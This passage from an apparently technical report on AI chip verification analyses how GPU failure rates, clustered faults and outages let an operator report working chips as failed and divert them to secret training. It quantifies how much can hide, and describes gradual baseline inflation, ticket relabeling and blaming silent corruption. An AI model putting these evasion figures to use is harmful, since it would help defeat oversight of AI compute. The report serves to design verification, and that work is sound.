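The daily count would change far more. The verifier would see no faults on about two days out of three and at least 72 on the others, instead of around 30 every day. A rule that flagged any day with more than 50 faults would almost never raise a false alarm if faults were independent, but with groups of 72 it would raise one about every third day.

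Faults often share a cause. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for AI cluster failures, cites studies in which systematic failures were orders of magnitude more common than random ones. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) models GPU replacements on Titan, where each cage held up to 32 GPUs that shared power and cooling. In this model, one or more replacements in a cage raised the odds of replacing another GPU there the following month by about half, other things being equal. In a version that separated single from multiple replacements, two or more raised the odds by a factor of about 2.4.

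That analysis excludes the mass replacement of defective units, so Titan's corroded resistors don't fully explain the clustering. Technicians who have already opened a cage can replace other aging GPUs with little extra work, which may partly explain it. A verifier could therefore see several serial numbers change in one place within two months when only one chip has failed.

Power failures cause the largest groups. In eight years, 15 power problems shut down all of Blue Waters. Ten of them started outside the facility, mostly because of weather. Each GPU lost power 1.9 times a year on average, about 17 times the rate of GPU faults in the Llama 3 run. At that rate, a single site with 100,000 chips would have about 190,000 lost contacts a year from about two outages. Blue Waters had no backup power, so a modern data center might have fewer such outages. A verifier would still need to count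 each outage as one event, or lost contacts from power failures would far outnumber the anomalies in every other row of the table.

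## How much tampering these anomalies could hide

An operator who wanted to use working chips in secret could report them as failed and take them out of service. A verifier who only counted failures would see more of them than it expected. The number of extra failures the operator could report without raising suspicion depends mostly on how well the verifier knows the normal failure rate.

### The smallest excess that a count reveals

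Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips removes 9% of them as failed in a normal year. The 9% is illustrative. TrendForce relays this estimate, which is based on interruptions in the Llama 3 run rather than replacements. Published replacement rates range from 0.36% to 11%.

At 9%, the verifier expects 9,000 withdrawals a year. If failures are independent and the verifier knows the rate exactly, the standard deviation is √9,000, or about 95 chips. An excess of about 190 chips, or two standard deviations, would look suspicious, because chance alone would produce one that large in only about 2% of years.

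Now suppose the verifier knows the rate only to within 10%, meaning that its estimate has a standard error of 900 chips. The two sources of error combine as squares:

standard deviation = √(9,000 + 900²) ≈ 905

Two standard deviations are now about 1,800 chips, nearly ten times as many as before. Chance contributes almost nothing to this figure, since the standard deviation would be 900 without it. The verifier would need to know the rate to within about 1% before random variation mattered as much as its own ignorance. (In a fleet of 1,000 chips, the two would matter about equally at 10%.)

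An operator who diverted exactly two standard deviations' worth of chips would cross the detection threshold only half the time. The chance of detection would reach 90% at about 310 diverted chips if the verifier knew the rate exactly, and at about 3,000 if it knew the rate to within 10%.

Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem. Over five years, chance adds a standard deviation of only about 210 to an expected 45,000 withdrawals. But an error in the assumed rate repeats every year, so its standard deviation grows to 4,500, and the operator could divert about 9,000 chips in total before the excess reached two standard deviations. The verifier can't learn the true rate by watching this operator either, because if the operator diverts 1,800 chips every year, 10,800 withdrawals a year will look normal.

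According to Shavit's table of training runs, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on the recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla would take one H100 about 115,000 days at its theoretical peak speed. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about half of peak speed. In a year at that speed, 1,800 hidden H100s could train nearly three such models, and 190 could train one model the size of PaLM.

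Actual replacement rates are much less certain than the 10% assumed in the example. Delta's H100 rate of 0.8% would mean 800 replacements a year, but its 95% interval extends to 3%, or 3,000 replacements. A verifier relying on that record would have little basis for objecting to 3,000, so 2,200 chips beyond the expected 800 could disappear, even though the expected rate is less than a tenth of the example's.

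### Failures that arrive in groups

The calculation so far assumes that chips fail independently. The table shows the effect of withdrawing them a whole server or rack at a time, with the same average of 9,000 chips a year.

| Chips withdrawn together | Two standard deviations, rate known exactly | Two standard deviations, rate known to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 1,800 |
| 8 (a server) | 540 | 1,900 |
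| 72 (a Blackwell rack) | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Grouping by server makes little difference if the rate is uncertain. Grouping by rack adds about a third and would nearly cancel the benefit of knowing the rate exactly.

Some shared causes affect far more than one rack. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that Titan went through three rework cycles, two of them on the GPUs' mechanical assembly. An operator would presumably announce such a campaign in advance, so the verifier would not mistake it for an excess of failures. But with thousands of chips removed at once, the verifier could easily miss a few hundred that were never reinstalled. It would have to count the chips both when they are removed and when they are put back.

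### Comparing operators that run the same chip

A weakness in a chip's design or driver should affect everyone who uses the chip. If ten operators run the same chip model and one reports far more failures than the others, the verifier has reason to look more closely at that operator.

But failure rates also differ between honest operators. Technicians swapped GPUs on Meta's RSC-1 cluster at about three times the rate on RSC-2, although the two clusters share a design and an owner. An operator with a true failure rate of 3% could therefore report 9%, divert 6,000 of its 100,000 chips every year, and differ no more from an honest competitor than Meta's clusters do from each other. Including more operators would improve the estimate of the average rate but wouldn't reduce the variation between operators. If honest rates had a standard deviation of 30% of the average, two standard deviations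 would be 5,400 chips, however many operators took part.

Operators also count different events as failures. Lablup detected failures mainly from XID codes, while ByteDance's Minder system classifies them from metrics collected across the cluster. Adding a health check can raise the count, as it did on RSC-1.

A verifier could reduce these differences by requiring operators to define failures the same way and comparing only fleets with similar workloads. If heavier use explains the higher rate on RSC-1, as Kokolis and colleagues suspect, adjusting for workload might remove much of that gap. Tracking changes over time would also help, because a bad driver should raise every operator's count at once, so a rise at only one operator would need a local explanation. But two clusters are too few to show how much honest operators would still differ after these adjustments.

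### Separating counts by age and fault type

Records from Titan support breaking the total into smaller counts. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analyzed GPU failure times recorded by serial number, position and type of failure. They excluded GPUs installed from 2016 onward because an earlier analysis had found that these failed through different mechanisms and that pooling them with the older ones would be misleading. The older GPUs lost contact with the host most often at around 3.5 years old. Their double-bit memory errors peaked twice, once near the same age.

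A verifier who knew this pattern would expect more failures from a fleet approaching 3.5 years and would not mistake the rise for diversion. Counting withdrawals by category could also reduce the uncertainty in the total. Suppose the 9,000 expected withdrawals fall into nine categories of 1,000, and the verifier knows each category's rate to within 10%. If the nine errors are independent, they partly cancel, and two standard deviations fall from 1,800 chips to about 630. An operator who put all its false failures into one category could hide fewer, because 210 extra would stand out there.

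Errors in the counts may not be independent, though. On Titan, lost contact and double-bit errors were both typical signs of a failing resistor, so misjudging that one cause would have made both counts wrong. Smaller categories also provide less evidence. Min and colleagues could not model the newer GPUs by location, because few had failed and most locations had no failures.

The operator also chooses how to label maintenance tickets. In the ByteDance cluster that Sun and colleagues studied, 41% of tickets were for hardware faults, 13% for problems with the facility or its environment, and 46% for software. Relabeling a tenth of the software tickets as hardware would raise the hardware count by 11%, more than the uncertainty assumed in the main example.

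The verifier can partly get around this by grouping failures according to facts that someone else can confirm. The manufacturer knows when it made each serial number, and an inspector can check which slot a chip occupied. The slot matters because GPUs in the top cage of a Titan cabinet failed sooner than those in the bottom cage, according to *SSH-Net*. A careful operator could still imitate the expected pattern by choosing which chips to report. Counting each group separately is therefore better at preventing false alarms about aging fleets than at catching an operator who does this.

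### Repeating a failed check

Many chips that fail to respond are unavailable only briefly. If outages average an hour or two, as on Delta, most chips that miss one request would respond to a second the next day.

A second rerun is also useful after a failed recomputation. If it matches the operator's original result, the error was in the verifier's first rerun. If two reruns on different chips agree with each other but not with the original, the original is wrong. Baker and colleagues recommend this approach for inference, arguing that hardware errors are very rare. They cite studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. ByteDance's AEGIS found roughly 510 silent corruption incidents per billion GPU-hours, about 17 times that rate, mostly because it was finding defective GPUs rather than one-off memory errors.

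Repeating the check removes the verifier's own errors, which would make up about half of benign mismatches if the verifier's GPUs were as reliable as ByteDance's. But when the original result is wrong, repetition can't show whether the operator was honest, because either a defective GPU or a forged record could be the cause. It also wouldn't reduce the figure of 1,800 chips in the main example, since a chip reported as dead isn't expected to respond again.

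### Having failed parts returned

If the operator has to hand over every chip it reports as failed, the verifier no longer needs to know the normal failure rate. It can match each chip removed from service to one that was handed over, and a diverted chip will have no match.

Shavit suggests moving randomly chosen chips to a neutral site for inspection, and failed chips could be sent there too. A serial number burned into the chip can be read physically as well as digitally, so inspectors could still identify a chip that no longer works. The operator could remove storage devices before the move to protect its data.

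The verifier could request a random sample of the failed parts rather than all of them. If 1,800 of 10,800 reported failures were false, one in six would have no corresponding part, and requesting the parts for 20 random reports would expose at least one false report with 97% probability. If only 190 of 9,190 were false, about 145 requests would give a 95% chance. Counting reported failures would expose those 190 only about half the time, even if the verifier knew the failure rate exactly.

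A returned chip cannot do secret work while the verifier holds it, whether or not it was ever broken. Custody therefore prevents diversion even if diagnostic tools miss so many defects that a large share of returned chips pass every test.

The operator might also use a chip in secret and return it later, or return it only when asked. A 14-day deadline for returning failed chips would limit this misuse to the chips between withdrawal and return, about 345 of the 9,000 at any moment. Counterfeits are harder to deal with, because an operator could put a false serial number on a scrap chip, and the verifier would need to examine some of the returned parts in a laboratory. Requiring returns also doesn't address forged training records or chips that someone has altered and left in their racks.

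### When the operator keeps the records

Most of these methods rely on information from the operator being inspected, who decides when to report a failure, what to call it and how long to say a repair took. The published rates that would serve as a baseline also come from operators' logs.

An operator could raise the baseline gradually. If it overstated its failures by another 5% each year, the reported count would rise from 9,000 to about 11,500 in five years. No single year's increase would exceed 550 chips, which is well within two standard deviations if the verifier knows the rate to within 10%.

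Silent data corruption makes the problem worse because it usually doesn't show up in sensor readings. An operator who forged part of a training record could blame a defective GPU, and the hardware-health monitoring and error-correcting memory that Baker and colleagues suggest would not expose the false claim.

Nuclear inspectors also depend on the party they inspect. Baker describes how states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check these accounts with their own measurements, surveillance and examination of the facility's layout. The strongest systems in wide use have had no known major failures, though they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. This suggests that self-reported records can work for chips if the verifier can check them independently, and that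 the greatest danger is hardware that has left the declared site.

A verifier of AI chips could measure several things without relying on the operator's logs:

- **Replies.** The verifier can keep its own record of when each chip answered, so the operator cannot change the date on which contact ended.
- **Power.** Baker and colleagues propose electricity meters on the units that supply each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. A server that draws full power after its chips have supposedly failed would need an explanation. A single meter for the whole data center would be too coarse, because 1,800 chips are only 1.8% of the fleet and Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.
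- **Failure rates.** The verifier could run the same chip model itself. At 9% a year, about 1,100 chips would produce 100 failures in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. Reaching 1% would take more than 110,000 GPU-years.
- **Suspected defects.** The verifier could take custody of a GPU that the operator blames for a mismatch and replay the original work on it. A reproduced error would strongly support the operator's explanation.

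Each of these has limits. The verifier's own chips may fail at a different rate from the operator's, as Meta's two clusters show, and a meter cannot register a chip that someone has taken elsewhere. In a reference cluster of 1,100 chips, the verifier would also find only three or four SDC-defective GPUs a year, far too few for a useful baseline. A suspected GPU that passes a replay may still be defective, because some defective GPUs fail only once in millions of attempts.

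Even so, an operator could not blame silent corruption indefinitely. The earlier estimate was about 0.4 benign mismatches a year for a verifier that replays 1,000 GPU-hours a day, including mismatches caused by errors in its own reruns. At that rate, three or more independent mismatches in one year would occur by chance less than once a century. One defective GPU can cause several mismatches, so the verifier should count the chips involved instead. The estimate is a lower bound, and if the true rate were ten times higher, three mismatches in a year would be unremarkable.

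### A few chips and a large campaign

A large secret training run uses many chips for a long time, which gives the verifier many chances to find one of them. In Shavit's scheme, inspecting one chip with a record of the forbidden run is enough to catch it, so larger runs require fewer inspections. For an owner of 100,000 chips, the 60 inspections a year mentioned earlier are enough to catch a run that needs about 4,000 H100s for a year. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which needs only ten H100s for a year, would take about 24,300 inspections, or nearly a quarter of the fleet.

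These figures assume that inspectors can select any chip the operator used. The operator could remove a chip from the list by reporting it as failed, so inspectors would also need to draw from recently withdrawn chips. A campaign that withdrew 4,000 chips in one year would also push that year's withdrawals more than four standard deviations above normal in the main example. If the campaign spread them over four years, the excess would be 1,000 a year, which is only about one standard deviation.

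Counting withdrawals cannot detect tampering with a handful of chips, because ten extra withdrawals among 9,000 are about a tenth of a standard deviation, even when the verifier knows the rate exactly. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to detecting the use of thousands of chips for several months. This is partly because 100 high-end gaming GPUs have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a verifier who wanted to rule out secret use of a few dozen AI chips would have to monitor gamers' computers as well.

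Ten chips could still matter if the operator used them to learn how to defeat the security of all the others. Shavit notes that an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector could find. An operator practicing these attacks would have a strong reason to report the damaged chips as failed and destroy them. Requiring the operator to return failed chips would work better here than counting failures, though the verifier would need to examine nearly every part rather than a sample.

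### Why a count cannot settle a single case

Even if the verifier proved that 1,800 of 10,800 reported failures were false, a chip picked at random from those 10,800 would have only a one in six chance of having been diverted. Accusing the operator over that chip would probably be wrong. A normal number of reported failures doesn't rule out that a particular chip was diverted either, because an operator could divert a few chips in a year with unusually few real failures.

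One server's failure history is rarely enough to distinguish tampering from an ordinary fault. Even with full access to Meta's logs, Kokolis and colleagues found it hard to identify failure-prone servers quickly, because a meaningful pattern took a long time to emerge. Proof about a particular chip has to come from the chip itself, for example from its presence in a box of returned parts, a broken seal, or an error that recurs when the verifier replays the work.

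The verifier can still use a suspicious count to decide where to look for such proof. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The verifier could start by asking for clarification, then inspect the suspicious site more often or request more of its failed parts. If that didn't help, it could seek more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, demand that the operator switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. Focused investigations burden the operator too, which gives an honest one a reason to keep good records and return parts promptly.

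Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties, to deter an operator from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. An operator could do this by diverting chips under cover of ordinary failures, but a penalty based on the failure count alone would also hit honest operators. If the threshold were two standard deviations above the expected count, and the counts of 20 honest operators varied independently, at least one operator would cross it by chance in more than a third of years.
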